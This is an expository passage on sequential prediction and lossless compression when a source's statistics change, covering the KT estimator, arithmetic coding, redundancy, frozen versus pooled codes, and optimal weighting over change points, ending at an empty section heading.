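# Prediction and compression when the data source changes over time

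## Prediction, code length and stationary sources

Sequential prediction assigns a probability to each next symbol of a sequence, using only the symbols before it. The symbols may be letters of a text, bits of a file or readings from a sensor. Lossless data compression rewrites such a sequence in fewer bits so that a reader can recover the original exactly. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, a good predictor is a good compressor, and vice versa. Much of the theory assumes a stationary source, one whose statistics stay the same over time. Text, sensor readings and consumer demand often break that assumption, because vocabulary shifts, instruments age, and shoppers buy different things in December. A predictor that learned from one stretch of data then has to work on another, where it usually uses extra bits. Evidence on how many extra bits it uses comes from theorems,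 artificial sources, compressed files, language models tested on text newer than their training data, and forecasters in daily use.

### Probabilities as code lengths

When a predictor assigns probability p to the symbol that then occurs, encoding that symbol takes about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1000 takes almost ten.

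A decoder has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of L bits therefore uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of all possible bit streams, those that start with it, and the fractions for all codewords cannot add up to more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). Probabilities also add up to 1, and the code with the shortest average length gives each symbol a fraction equal to its probability p, which makes L equal to −log₂ p. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that one can also read any valid set of code lengths as a set of probabilities. For example, the sizes of the files a zip program produces imply probabilities, even though the program never outputs any.

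If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a predictor that uses this probability has a loss of 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails, or 0.47 bits per toss on average. This average is the coin's entropy, and no lossless code can average fewer bits per toss. Over a whole sequence the predicted probabilities multiply, so the losses add. Their sum is the predictor's log loss, or code length.

### From predictions to a file

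The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator is a simple predictor for sequences of zeros and ones. It predicts a 1 with probability (ones seen + 1/2) / (symbols seen + 1). The added half matters because the bare proportion of ones would give probability zero to the first 1 after an initial run of zeros, and encoding that 1 would take infinitely many bits.

Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, applies the rule to the string 01010. The rule gives the five symbols, in order, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8 and 1/2. Their product is 3/256, so the code length is about 6.4 bits. The probability that the sixth symbol is 1 is then 5/12 under the rule.

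A file cannot contain four tenths of a bit. Arithmetic coding gets round this by encoding the whole sequence at once, as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it cuts the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities and keeps the piece belonging to the symbol that occurred. With the lower piece standing for 0, the string 01010 goes like this:

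| Symbol | Zeros and ones seen before | KT probability of the symbol | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 to 7/16 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 3/8 | 53/128 to 7/16 |
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 1/2 | 106/256 to 109/256 |

The last interval is 3/256 wide, which is exactly the probability of the string. The encoder needs enough binary digits to pick out a number inside it. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) rounds the code length up and adds one. Here that gives the eight-bit codeword 01101010, the binary form of 106/256.

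The decoder is told that the string has five symbols, and it repeats the encoder's cuts. It has no counts yet, so it cuts at 1/2, finds 106/256 below the cut and writes 0. It now has the same counts that the encoder had at this point, so it computes the same probabilities and cuts at 3/8. The number lies above the cut, so it writes 1. Three more comparisons recover the rest. The eight-bit codeword is longer than the five-bit string, but Willems and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, a codeword is always less than two bits longer than −log₂ of the sequence's probability, however long the sequence is. For a million symbols, this overhead is negligible.

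Log loss is also what language models are usually trained to minimise, so their training already has maximum compression as its objective, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. Researchers can estimate a compressed size from the model's loss without running an encoder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains. This estimate describes an ideal file and leaves out the model itself, which sender and receiver must both hold and which may take up many gigabytes. They must also compute identical probabilities. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, explain that graphics processors can round differently when they add numbers in a different order, and that one wrongly decoded symbol then corrupts the context for everything after it. Their coding method tolerates small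 mismatches by using a modest number of extra bits. These practical problems do not affect log loss as a measure of prediction.

### Redundancy

Some data are harder to predict than others, so code length alone is a poor measure of a predictor. Redundancy is the number of extra bits a predictor uses compared with a stated reference, usually the true source. If the source gives the sequence x probability μ(x) and the predictor gives it ρ(x), the redundancy is log₂ μ(x) − log₂ ρ(x). In online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequential decisions, the same quantity is called regret.

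On a single sequence, redundancy can be negative. If a fair coin lands tails eight times in a row, the code length is eight bits under the true source but only about 2.3 bits under the KT estimator, which quickly raises the probability it assigns to tails. Averaged over everything the source might produce, however, redundancy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and predictor, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and is never negative.

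The KT estimator's redundancy is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits on every binary sequence of length n, measured against any fixed coin bias, including the one that fits the sequence best in hindsight. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) restates this bound from Willems and colleagues and builds on it. The bound is about 6 bits for a thousand symbols and 11 for a million. For the sequence 01010, the best-fitting bias gives a 1 with probability 2/5 and needs 4.9 bits. The KT estimator needs 6.4 bits, which is 1.6 more before rounding and within the bound of 2.2.

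These few bits are needed because the predictor doesn't know the bias at the start, and no rule can avoid them for every coin. Ryabko reports a theorem by Krichevsky that every predictor has an average redundancy of at least ½ log₂ n, up to a constant, on some coin. Laplace's older rule, which adds 1 to each count instead of ½, has a guaranteed upper bound on redundancy about twice as large.

### Stationary sources and universal codes

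A source is stationary when the probability of any given block of symbols does not depend on when the block begins. Successive symbols may still depend on each other. For example, a stationary source of English-like text can produce *u* after *q* nearly every time, as long as the probability of doing so is the same on page 900 as on page 1.

Most theorems also require the source to be ergodic, which means roughly that one long sample is enough to estimate all its statistics. Suppose someone randomly picks one of two coins with different biases and tosses that coin forever. The resulting sequence is stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, and the tosses don't show the other coin's bias. Formally, a stationary source is ergodic if every set of sequences that a shift in time leaves unchanged has probability 0 or 1.

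A universal code is a single code whose redundancy per symbol goes to zero for every source in a stated class. For coins of unknown bias, the KT estimator is enough. For sources with memory, Ryabko describes a simple extension that keeps a separate pair of counts for each context, meaning the last m symbols, and applies the KT rule within each. Redundancy rises steeply with m because the code must learn a separate bias for each of the 2^m contexts. With ten symbols of memory and a million symbols of data, the guaranteed redundancy is about 10,200 bits, compared with 11 for the memoryless case. A weighted average of these predictors over all values of m is universal for every stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet. The Lempel–Ziv codes, the family behind zip, have the same property but use a different method.

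Even for a stationary source, the guarantee is only that the average error goes to zero in the long run, so a user with a finite file still has to ask how much data is enough. Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, recall that no useful rate of convergence exists for the class of all stationary ergodic sources. The redundancy per symbol goes to zero for each source, but for any code and any proposed rate, the convergence is slower for some source. Individual predictions can also stay poor. Ryabko cites a result that, for any predictor of binary sequences, there is a stationary ergodic source on which the predictor makes errors of almost half a bit infinitely often.

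### Kinds of change

The statistics of a source can change abruptly, as when an archive passes from English to French or a factory replaces a sensor. The moment of such a change is called a change point. Gradual change is usually called drift. The distinction affects how researchers measure the amount of change. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) describes two lines of theory, one that counts the switches and one that measures the total distance the statistics have moved.

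Sources also differ in whether old conditions return. Electricity demand on a winter evening, for example, resembles demand on other winter evenings more than demand in the previous July. A predictor benefits from keeping what it learned long ago if those conditions return, but otherwise old data may only make its predictions worse.

The theory of coding has mostly worked with abrupt change, in the form of piecewise stationary sources. The definition in Veness and colleagues starts by dividing the times 1 to n into successive segments, where segment k runs from time aₖ to time bₖ and has its own stationary source μₖ. The probability of the whole sequence is the product over the segments:

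μ(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ₖ μₖ(x from time aₖ to time bₖ)

Suppose the first six symbols come from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, and the next four from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.2. The probability of all ten symbols is the probability of the first six under the first coin multiplied by the probability of the last four under the second. The predictor receives only the symbols, not the positions where the segments begin or the coin used in each.

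The definition is very broad. Two segments may share the same source, so it covers returning regimes, and a chain of short segments can approximate drift. Every symbol could even form its own segment, so any sequence would fit. Calling a source piecewise stationary is therefore informative only when there are far fewer segments than symbols, which is why the bounds proved for such sources include a penalty for each segment.

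### When a changing source is stationary

Whether a source counts as changing depends partly on the model used to describe it. Consider two coins that give a 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. A hidden mechanism tosses one of them, and before each toss it swaps coins with probability 1/100, so a run with one coin lasts 100 tosses on average. Someone who watches 50 tosses will probably see a single steady coin, while someone who watches 300 will see a source that seems to have changed two or three times and may conclude that its statistics vary.

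However, the swapping rule never changes. The source is a hidden Markov process, in which an unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and the visible symbol depends on the state. *Exponential Bounds for Convergence of Entropy Rate Approximations in Hidden Markov Models* (2012) states that such a process is stationary if every state can be reached from every other and the first state is drawn according to the states' long-run frequencies (here 1/2 for each coin). It is also ergodic, as *Ziv-Merhav estimation for hidden-Markov processes* (2024) notes for processes with finitely many states. A universal code will therefore approach the best possible rate on this source without any provision for change.

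The KT estimator does poorly on this source of swapped coins because it ignores the order of the symbols. About half the symbols in a long sequence are ones, so its prediction settles near 1/2 and it uses about one bit per symbol. A predictor that always knew which coin was in use would need 0.47 bits. Describing the swaps adds at most 0.08 bits per symbol, so the true entropy rate lies between 0.47 and 0.55, and the KT estimator wastes almost half its bits. A version with separate counts for each recent context does much better, since a context such as 1110111 makes it nearly certain which coin is in use, but it needs enough data to fill in its counts. With only a few hundred symbols, a method made for change points may well perform better, even though the source is stationary.

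The same ambiguity has caused trouble in the study of bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of its pick. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives the example of an option whose chance of paying is redrawn before every round as either 0 or 1, with equal odds. The option changes constantly under this description, but its payoffs are equivalent to tosses of a fair coin, so no experiment could tell the two descriptions apart. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy argue that a definition should depend only on what the learner can observe. Min and Russo report a related difference in terminology. Writers on bandits say "nonstationary" when the hidden state changes, while in probability theory the word requires differences one could predict in advance, such as lower payoffs at night.

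How the source is described also determines the reference against which redundancy is measured. In the example of Liu and colleagues, the rival option gives a reward of 0.8 per round. An oracle that sees the hidden draws averages 0.9 and the best possible learner averages 0.8, so the usual measure assigns that learner a regret of 0.1 per round indefinitely. In coding, the oracle would need no bits to encode the redrawn option, while every real predictor would need one bit per symbol. Results on piecewise stationary sources generally measure redundancy against a code designed with the change points and probabilities known. Part of the redundancy they report therefore comes from lacking this information, and a fair evaluation compares a method's redundancy with the lowest that any method could achieve without it.

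### What predictors do with the past

A frozen model is one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Adler and Tang call compressors that use such a model "offline". Someone trains the model on separate files and gives the same copy to the sender and receiver. The model does not reduce the weight of what it learned as that information gets older.

The KT estimator updates after every symbol but gives all past symbols equal weight. After a thousand symbols, one more changes its prediction by less than 0.001. This is right for a stationary coin, since each old toss is as informative as a new one. After a change point, however, the estimator adapts slowly, because the old counts outweigh the new ones for a long time.

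Other predictors discount the past, for example by letting old counts decay, starting afresh when the data seem to have changed, or averaging over many possible positions of the change points. On a stationary source, discounting throws away good data and makes the estimates noisier than necessary.

A model with frozen weights can still adapt its predictions when the source changes. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on many piecewise stationary sequences and then fixed their weights. Given a new sequence, a trained network still adjusted its predictions soon after each change point, because those predictions depended on the symbols it had just read. This in-context adaptation requires memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions ignore earlier symbols cannot do the same in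 general, whatever its size. A frozen language model can therefore give less weight to older text in its context, but what it learned in training does not change.

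## What a code built for a stationary source loses when the source changes

After the source changes, a frozen model and a predictor that weights all past symbols equally both use more bits than necessary. The frozen model keeps wasting bits at the same rate for as long as the new conditions last, but the equal-weight predictor recovers after a delay that depends on how much old data it has counted.

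### The loss of a frozen code

Suppose someone fits a code to a source Q, fixes it, and then uses it on data from another source P. The code spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on symbol x, while the best code for the new data would spend −log₂ P(x). Symbol x now turns up with probability P(x), so the average loss per symbol is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. The code does not adapt to the new data, so the loss is the same on the thousandth symbol as on the first. If the predictions depend on context, the formula applies to the next-symbol probabilities in each context, and the loss is the average over contexts. A frozen language model can therefore lose less than its training data alone would suggest, because Q is its predictions given the recent text.

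The loss from using a fixed code depends on the direction of the change. A code built for a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.01 loses 2.33 bits per flip on a fair coin, while a code built for the fair coin loses only 0.92 bits per flip on the biased one. The first code uses 6.6 bits for each 1 because ones were rare in the source it was built for, whereas the second uses one bit for every flip.

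Suppose a source produces 1,000 flips of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.1, then 1,000 flips of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9. Each coin has an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip, so a code designed with knowledge of both coins and the change point would need about 938 bits. A code that always assumes a probability of 0.1 is ideal for the first half. In the second half, about nine flips in ten are ones, and the code uses 3.32 bits for each, which raises the average to 3.00 bits per flip. The divergence, 2.54 bits per flip, is the excess over the entropy. The total is about 3,474 bits, more than the 2,000 needed to store the flips uncompressed.

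The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit, and the largest losses come from events that seemed almost impossible from the old data. Suppose a code for sensor readings gives a fault signal a probability of one in a million, and after a change the fault occurs in one reading out of ten. Each fault signal then takes about 20 bits, which adds about two bits to the average reading. If the code gives the signal probability zero, the loss is infinite. *Extrinsic Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2013) includes this convention in its definition of the divergence. In practice, an arithmetic coder can't encode the signal, because its part of the interval has no width.

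A frozen code can limit this damage by reserving some probability for unexpected symbols. If a code for bytes spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all 256 values, it uses at most 0.015 bits more than the original code on any byte, and never more than 14.7 bits in total for one byte. The KT estimator needs no such reserve because it adds a half to each count, but it can still be slow to adjust when a rare symbol becomes common. After a million zeros, it uses 21 bits for the first 1, and if more ones follow immediately, it still uses almost 17 bits for the tenth.

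### The loss from pooling all past data

The KT estimator keeps learning after the change, but it adds the new counts to the old ones. Over two equally long segments from P and Q, its counts approach those of the half-and-half mixture M = ½P + ½Q. A code for M averages H(M) bits per symbol, where H stands for entropy, while separate codes for the two segments would average ½H(P) + ½H(Q). The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

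JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

*Likelihood-free Model Choice for Simulator-based Models with the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2022) explains the same quantity using symbols drawn at random from either source. A single code has to encode them all, and its redundancy is measured against an encoder that is told which source each symbol came from. When a source changes, the symbols arrive in two blocks instead of being mixed at random. The KT estimator still needs as many bits for the original sequence as for a shuffled copy, because its total code length depends only on the number of zeros and ones.

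For the two coins, M is a fair coin with an entropy of one bit. The divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per flip, or 1,062 bits over the 2,000 flips. Learning the pooled bias adds about six bits, which brings the total code length to about 2,006 bits, slightly worse than no compression. The table compares the codes, assuming exactly 100 ones in the first half and 900 in the second. All figures are in bits and rounded.

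| Code | First 1,000 flips | Second 1,000 flips | Total | Above the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins and the change point known | 469 | 469 | 938 | 0 |
| Frozen at 0.1 | 469 | 3,005 | 3,474 | 2,536 |
| KT estimator, all flips pooled | 474 | 1,532 | 2,006 | 1,068 |
| KT estimator, restarted at the change | 474 | 474, plus 11 to name the change point | 960 | 22 |

The restarted estimator has to learn two biases instead of one, and each takes about five bits to learn. Specifying one of 2,000 possible restart positions takes log₂ 2000, or about 11 bits. An encoder that has the whole file can find the best position and send it. A predictor that works symbol by symbol can't look ahead to find that position, so it must use a comparable number of bits in some other way.

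At the change, the pooled estimator's counts are 900 zeros and 100 ones. Each new flip adds, on average, 0.9 to the count of ones and 0.1 to the count of zeros, so the gap of 800 shrinks by 0.8 per flip and closes after 1,000 flips, when the sequence ends. Until then the estimator assigns a higher probability to a 0 than to a 1, although nine flips out of ten are ones. It needs about 3.0 bits per flip immediately after the change, 2.3 after 100 flips, 1.4 after 500 and 1.0 at the end. If the second coin continued for another 8,000 flips, the estimated probability of a 1 would reach 0.82, still below the true value of 0.9.

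Pooling nevertheless has a limit on its loss that freezing lacks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most one bit per symbol, since a coder could always use one bit to label each symbol with its source and then use the right code. Corander and colleagues also prove that it is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A code frozen on the first of two equal segments loses that half per symbol on average, because it loses nothing on the first segment. Pooling therefore never loses more than freezing on two equal segments, apart from the few bits needed for learning. For the two coins, pooling loses an average of 0.53 bits per flip and freezing loses 1.27.

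### Early and late changes

When the segments differ in length, the mixture has to reflect their shares. If a fraction γ of all symbols came from the old source, the general form given in *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) becomes

JS_γ(old, new) = H(γ·old + (1 − γ)·new) − γH(old) − (1 − γ)H(new)

Reznik (2026), in *Optimal Weighting of Training Data in Adaptive Coding*, analyses a KT estimator that starts with the counts of ℓ old symbols and then encodes n new ones. For a binary alphabet, its redundancy on the new symbols is approximately

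½ log₂ ((ℓ + n) / ℓ) + (ℓ + n) · JS_γ(old, new)

The first term is the number of extra bits still needed for learning, and the second is the number added by the mismatch. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new flips, the terms are half a bit and 1,062 bits. An estimator starting from nothing would need about five extra bits to learn the second coin. The old data save roughly that many, but the mismatch adds more than two hundred times as many.

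The mismatch term is at most ℓ · D(old‖new), and it approaches this limit as new data accumulate. The ideal code for the new source would lose nothing on the new symbols and D(old‖new) on each of the ℓ old ones. A code based on the mixture can't lose more than that in total, because the mixture is the best single distribution for the combined data. An early change therefore causes a small total loss, however much new data follows, while a late change can cause a very large one.

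If the second coin replaces the first after 100 flips, the pooled estimator never loses more than 254 bits to the mismatch. By flip 2,000 it has lost about 230 of them, an average of 0.12 bits per new flip. If the change comes after 1,900 flips instead, the loss by flip 2,000 is again about 230 bits, because the two cases are symmetric. But that loss is spread over only 100 new flips, at 2.3 bits each, which is almost as bad as a frozen code. If the second coin stays in use, the estimator will eventually lose more than 4,500 further bits. The loss per symbol shrinks only as the share of new data in the pool grows, and the time needed to reach any given share is proportional to the length of the old segment.

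Reznik also tested pooling on ten English texts commonly used to compare compressors, including novels, a play, news and a bibliography. For each text, the KT estimator started either from nothing or with the character counts of the other nine, which totaled between 2.4 and 3.1 million characters. Pooling raised the average redundancy from 0.005 to 0.111 bits per character, about 23 times as much. On the bibliography, it rose from 0.013 to 0.603, or about 12% of the entropy of that text's characters. The old text was at least three times as long as the new one in every test, so all ten resemble a late change in the source. Giving the old counts a small weight worked better on every text than ignoring them or using them in full.

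These texts are all in English and differ mainly in genre, so even a modest change was enough to make old data harmful at full weight. However, the coder used only the frequencies of characters and ignored their order. Reznik chose this crude model to isolate the effect of the weights. The results therefore don't show how much a compressor that uses context would lose on the same texts.

### Guarantees for stationary sources

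The main codes in wide use are universal for stationary sources. *Time-universal data compression and prediction* (Ryabko, 2018) lists the main families: the Lempel–Ziv codes; prediction by partial matching (PPM), which predicts each symbol from the few before it; codes based on the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which rearranges a text to group similar contexts; and codes that build a small grammar for the file.

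No rate of convergence holds for all stationary ergodic sources, and convergence can be slow even for simple ones. *Scaling behaviour of entropy estimates* reports that on N independent flips of a biased coin, the excess length per flip of one Lempel–Ziv code shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. Halving the excess requires squaring the number of flips, for example from a thousand to a million. The KT estimator's excess shrinks much faster, roughly as (log N)/N, because it assumes more about the source. A code that assumes little may not have time to converge between two changes in the source.

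Small violations of ergodicity, the other half of the usual assumption, can also make universal codes suboptimal. In *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes*, V'yugin (2008) studies sequences that are not quite typical of an ergodic source. Their departure is measured by the randomness deficiency, roughly the number of bits by which a sequence is more regular than expected from its probability under the source. V'yugin proves that, for the class of all stationary ergodic sources, any universal code can lose its optimality even if this deficiency grows arbitrarily slowly. For ergodic Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on a limited stretch of the past, the Lempel–Ziv codes remain optimal as long as the deficiency per symbol goes to zero.

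In a method from Ryabko's 2018 paper, a user saves time by trying several compressors on the opening part of a file and then applying the one that performs best to the whole file. The proof that this works requires each compressor's bits per symbol to approach a limit, which Ryabko describes as "some stability" of the sequence. If a file opens with text and continues with images, the test may well select the wrong compressor.

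### Sources that are stationary on average

Some changing sources do fall under the classical theory. A source is asymptotically mean stationary if, for every event G, the probability of G averaged over all starting times approaches a limit. Gray (1990), in *Entropy and Information Theory*, writes this as

P̄(G) = lim (1/n) Σₖ P(G, observed k steps later), with k running from 0 to n − 1 and n going to infinity

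The limits form a stationary source, called the stationary mean. Gray's examples include processes with transients, such as an instrument that warms up before its readings settle. The two coins also qualify if the second one stays in use forever, and the stationary mean is then the second coin. A source that swaps coins every 1,000 flips forever also qualifies, because its averages converge.

Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, extended the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem to asymptotically mean stationary sources. By this theorem, −log₂ of the probability of a long sequence from a stationary ergodic source, divided by the sequence's length, approaches the entropy rate as the length grows. This makes the compressed size of a long sequence predictable. Fontana, Gray and Kieffer (1981), in *Asymptotically mean stationary channels*, stated that asymptotic mean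 stationarity is both necessary and sufficient for a source to satisfy the ergodic theorem, by which long-run averages converge, and the Shannon–McMillan theorem.

A source fails the condition if the two coins take turns and each turn is twice as long as the one before (1 flip, then 2, 4, 8 and so on). When a turn ends, it accounts for about half of all flips so far, so the overall share of ones swings between about 37% and 63% forever. The classical averages therefore don't exist, yet the source changes only 20 times or so in the first million flips. A restarted KT estimator would need fewer than 1,000 extra bits for these flips, including the bits that specify the change points, while the pooled estimator would need about half a million. The restarted estimator does well because the changes are rare. The condition doesn't measure how often a source changes, so it is a poor guide to how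 hard the changes are to handle.

### Individual sequences

In the late 1970s, Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel proved a guarantee that holds for every individual infinite sequence, without assuming a stationary source or even a probabilistic one. The guarantee is relative only to the best finite-state coder, a machine that reads symbols and writes bits, with memory limited by its fixed number of internal states.

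IIT Kanpur's lecture notes *Ziv-Lempel 78* (2017) define the benchmark, a sequence's finite-state compressibility, using the compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the original size, both in bits. The definition starts with the best ratio that any coder with at most s states achieves on the first n symbols. It holds s fixed and takes the limit of this ratio as n goes to infinity, or the upper limit if the ratio keeps fluctuating. It then takes the limit as s goes to infinity. The Lempel–Ziv code of 1978 achieves a ratio at least as good in the limit.

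Finite-state coders are stronger competitors than a single fixed coin because they have a little memory and can adapt to current conditions. On the original 2,000 flips, a KT estimator with separate counts for flips that follow a 0 and flips that follow a 1 needs about 1,370 bits instead of 2,006. *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (2024) proves that predictors of this kind, which use only a fixed number of recent symbols, can match any finite-state predictor in the limit. On the source with ever longer turns, a machine that uses the last 50 flips would almost always pick the right coin. The Lempel–Ziv code must therefore approach 0.47 bits per flip on that source, even though the source is not asymptotically mean stationary.

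The comparison is much less demanding when good prediction needs a long memory. Suppose an archive consists of blocks of random bits, each appearing twice in a row, with the blocks growing longer and longer. A coder with unlimited memory could encode each repeat as a copy of the block before it and halve the file. A finite-state coder can't store a block that exceeds its memory, so it saves nothing in the limit, and the guarantee would hold even if the Lempel–Ziv code saved nothing either. The guarantee is also weaker for real files because the number of states stays fixed while the sequence grows without bound. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the loss in the first 1,000 symbols after a change.

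## Averaging over possible change points

A sequential predictor can average over all the places where the source may have changed, since it can't look ahead to find a change point. If the averaging is done well, it uses about as many extra bits as sending the change points would, and for almost all changing sources no code can do much better.

### The minimum cost of a change

Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, studied sources with finitely many abrupt changes at unknown times. The result covers every uniquely decipherable code, meaning every code whose output has only one possible reading. For a string of n symbols, the minimum achievable redundancy per symbol is (log₂ n)/n bits for each change plus half of that for each unknown parameter of each segment. If there are C changes, and so C + 1 segments with k parameters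 each, the redundancy of the whole string is

C log₂ n + ½ k (C + 1) log₂ n bits

A coin has one parameter, its bias. With one change in 2,000 flips, the formula gives 11 bits for the change and 11 for the two biases, the same 22-bit total that the restarted KT estimator needed for the two coins. The formula includes only the terms that dominate in long strings, so it is approximate at any particular length.

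The ½ log₂ n bits per parameter agree with Krichevsky's bound for a single coin. A sample of n flips determines a bias only to within about 1/√n, so a code must specify one of about √n distinguishable values, which takes ½ log₂ n bits. The data determine a change point much more precisely. If the two coins differ clearly, the flips near the change usually narrow it down to a few positions, however long the string is. The number of distinguishable positions therefore grows in proportion to n, and specifying one takes about log₂ n bits.

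Merhav's bound holds for almost every combination of parameter values and almost every set of change times. It can't hold for all of them, because a code can be designed for particular change times. A code designed for a change exactly halfway through saves nearly log₂ n bits when the change does come there, but such codes beat the bound on only a negligible share of the possible sources. This makes the theorem stronger in one respect than a worst-case bound. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) cites a worst-case bound for a family of losses that includes log loss. Measured against the best predictor that switches at most C times, chosen in hindsight, any algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least the order of (C + 1) log n. That bound alone would allow much lower regret on typical sequences, but Merhav's theorem shows that typical changing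 sources also require a large extra code length.

Merhav also shows that a sequential encoder can attain the bound without knowing n in advance. An encoder that sees the whole file therefore has no advantage in the leading terms.

### Rare and frequent changes

If the number of changes stays fixed, the extra bits they require grow like log n, while the data grow like n. One change between two coins adds 22 bits in 2,000 flips, or 0.011 bits per flip. In a million flips it adds 40 bits, or 0.00004 per flip. The extra bits per symbol still go to zero if the number of changes increases, as long as the average segment keeps getting longer.

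If a change comes every 100 symbols on average, the overhead per symbol doesn't go to zero as the string gets longer. Merhav's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a finite number of changes. There are about 2^(0.081n) ways to place n/100 changes among n symbols, so specifying one of them takes about 0.081 bits per symbol at any length. A code may be able to avoid part of this overhead, since it can ignore a change between two nearly identical coins. But if the biases are unrelated, even a coder that is given all the change times has to learn a new bias every 100 symbols. That takes about three bits each time, or 0.03 bits per symbol, however long the string is.

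György and colleagues point out that if the reference may switch at every symbol, no algorithm can do about as well as it on every sequence. For example, if one predictor is always certain that the next symbol is 0 and another is always certain that it is 1, the best way of switching between them, chosen in hindsight, has zero loss on every binary string. No code can match this, because it would have to compress every possible file to zero bits.

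### Averaging over every segmentation

Suppose a predictor averages the probabilities that several codes assign to each string, giving one of the codes weight w. The average is at least w times that code's probability, so the predictor's code length is at most −log₂ w bits longer than that code's. This holds for every code in the average, including whichever turns out to be best.

The codes here all use the same base model, such as the KT estimator, and differ in when they restart it. Ten change points can be placed among 2,000 symbols in about 2.7 × 10²⁶ ways. An equally weighted average of the codes for these placements would use at most 88 bits more than the best of them, or about nine bits per change. But no computer can run that many codes one by one, and a predictor that doesn't know the number of changes has 2¹⁹⁹⁹ segmentations to consider.

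Frans Willems published a way to avoid this in 1996. Since the base model restarts at every change point, its next prediction depends only on when the current segment began. All segmentations with the same latest change point therefore lead to the same prediction, and the predictor can keep one weight for all of them. In the string 0011, for example, there are eight ways to divide the four positions into segments, but the segment containing the last position can begin in only four places. If it begins at the first symbol, the KT estimator uses 001 to predict the last symbol and gives 1 a probability of 3/8. If it begins at the second, third or fourth, the probability is 1/2, 3/4 or 1/2 respectively.

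The predictor averages these four numbers using the current weights. After the symbol arrives, it multiplies each weight by the probability that its starting point assigned to that symbol, which raises the relative weight of starting points that predicted well. It then moves a small part of each weight to a new starting point, in case the source changes next. The sizes of these transfers determine the prior probability of each segmentation.

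György and colleagues describe two versions of Willems's predictor. The fuller one also tracks the number of changes so far, and its redundancy is within an additive constant of the optimum. The simpler one ignores that number, and its redundancy grows at the optimal rate. Shamir and Merhav (1999), in *Low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*, improved the weighting so that its redundancy approaches the lower bound, including the constant factor.

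At symbol t, the simpler version still has to update t possible starting points. That adds up to n(n + 1)/2 updates for a string of n symbols, or about 500 billion when n is one million.

### Fewer starting points

A predictor can save time by dropping most of the starting points as the string gets longer, as Willems and Melven Krom did in *Live-and-die coding for binary piecewise I.I.D. sources* (1997). Veness and colleagues explain that this method follows only about log t starting points at time t, which is about 20 instead of a million at the millionth symbol. The total time falls from the order of n² to n log n. If the true start of the current segment has been dropped, however, the predictor has to use a later one and loses some of the data that still apply. Willems and Krom also proposed variants with lower redundancy that need more computation.

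György and colleagues put many such schemes into one family, with a setting γ that controls how many starting points the algorithm keeps. The running time is of order n^(1+γ) log n. The regret has the optimal order for any γ between 0 and 1, but at γ = 0 it is larger by a factor of log n. A user can therefore remove this extra factor by accepting a longer running time.

Shamir and Merhav also presented two schemes whose work per symbol doesn't grow with the length of the string. For a string of N symbols, the first has a redundancy per symbol of order (log N)/N if the changes are large, but only (log log N)/(log N) if they are small. The second always achieves √((log N)/N). Ignoring constant factors, the total redundancy for a million symbols is about 20 bits for the first scheme with large changes, 217,000 bits for the first scheme with small changes, and 4,500 bits for the second scheme.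 A coder can combine the two schemes and get the better result of the pair.

Shamir and Costello (2000) reached the lower bound with fixed work per symbol and fixed memory in *Asymptotically optimal low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*. Their proof requires a bounded number of changes and some regularity conditions, although they report that a scheme based on the same idea usually reaches optimal redundancy without those conditions. Shamir (2003) achieved the bound at low complexity for strings of unknown length in *On strongly sequential compression of sources with abrupt changes in statistics*. In theory, then, a fast scheme can match the optimal redundancy in the leading terms. But these schemes are for memoryless sources, whose symbols are independent within each segment, and their guarantees apply to very long strings.

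### Partition Tree Weighting

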